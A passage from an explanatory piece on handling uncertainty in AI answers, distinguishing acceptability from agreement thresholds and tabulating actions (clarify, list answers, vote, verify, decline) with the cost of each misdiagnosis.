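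This threshold applies to the chance that the answer is acceptable. A system that applied it to agreement instead would not name a *Frozen* princess, because its agreement of 67 per cent is below the 75 per cent threshold, even though 99 per cent of its answers are acceptable. It would also give a wrong answer if it repeated the same error often enough to pass the threshold.

The right action depends on why the answer is uncertain, and some misdiagnoses do much more harm than others. Asking the user an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, but taking a vote among sampled answers that repeat the same error can make a false answer look settled. When the diagnosis is in doubt, it makes sense to start with the action that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong.

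| Diagnosis | Action | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves out something the answer depends on | Ask for clarification | The user answers a needless question, and any reasoning error remains |
| The question is clear and has several right answers | List the valid answers | A wrong answer appears as a legitimate option, such as "5 or 3 pens" |
| There is one right answer, and the model gives it more often than any other | Take a vote | A repeated error wins and looks more certain, or a valid minority answer disappears |
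| There is one right answer, and the model may be repeating a mistake | Send the answer to a verifier, or check it against an outside source | The check wastes time on a sound answer, or a verifier that expects one answer rejects other valid ones |
| The chance of an acceptable answer is below the threshold, and no check is available | Decline to answer | The user loses an answer that was probably right |
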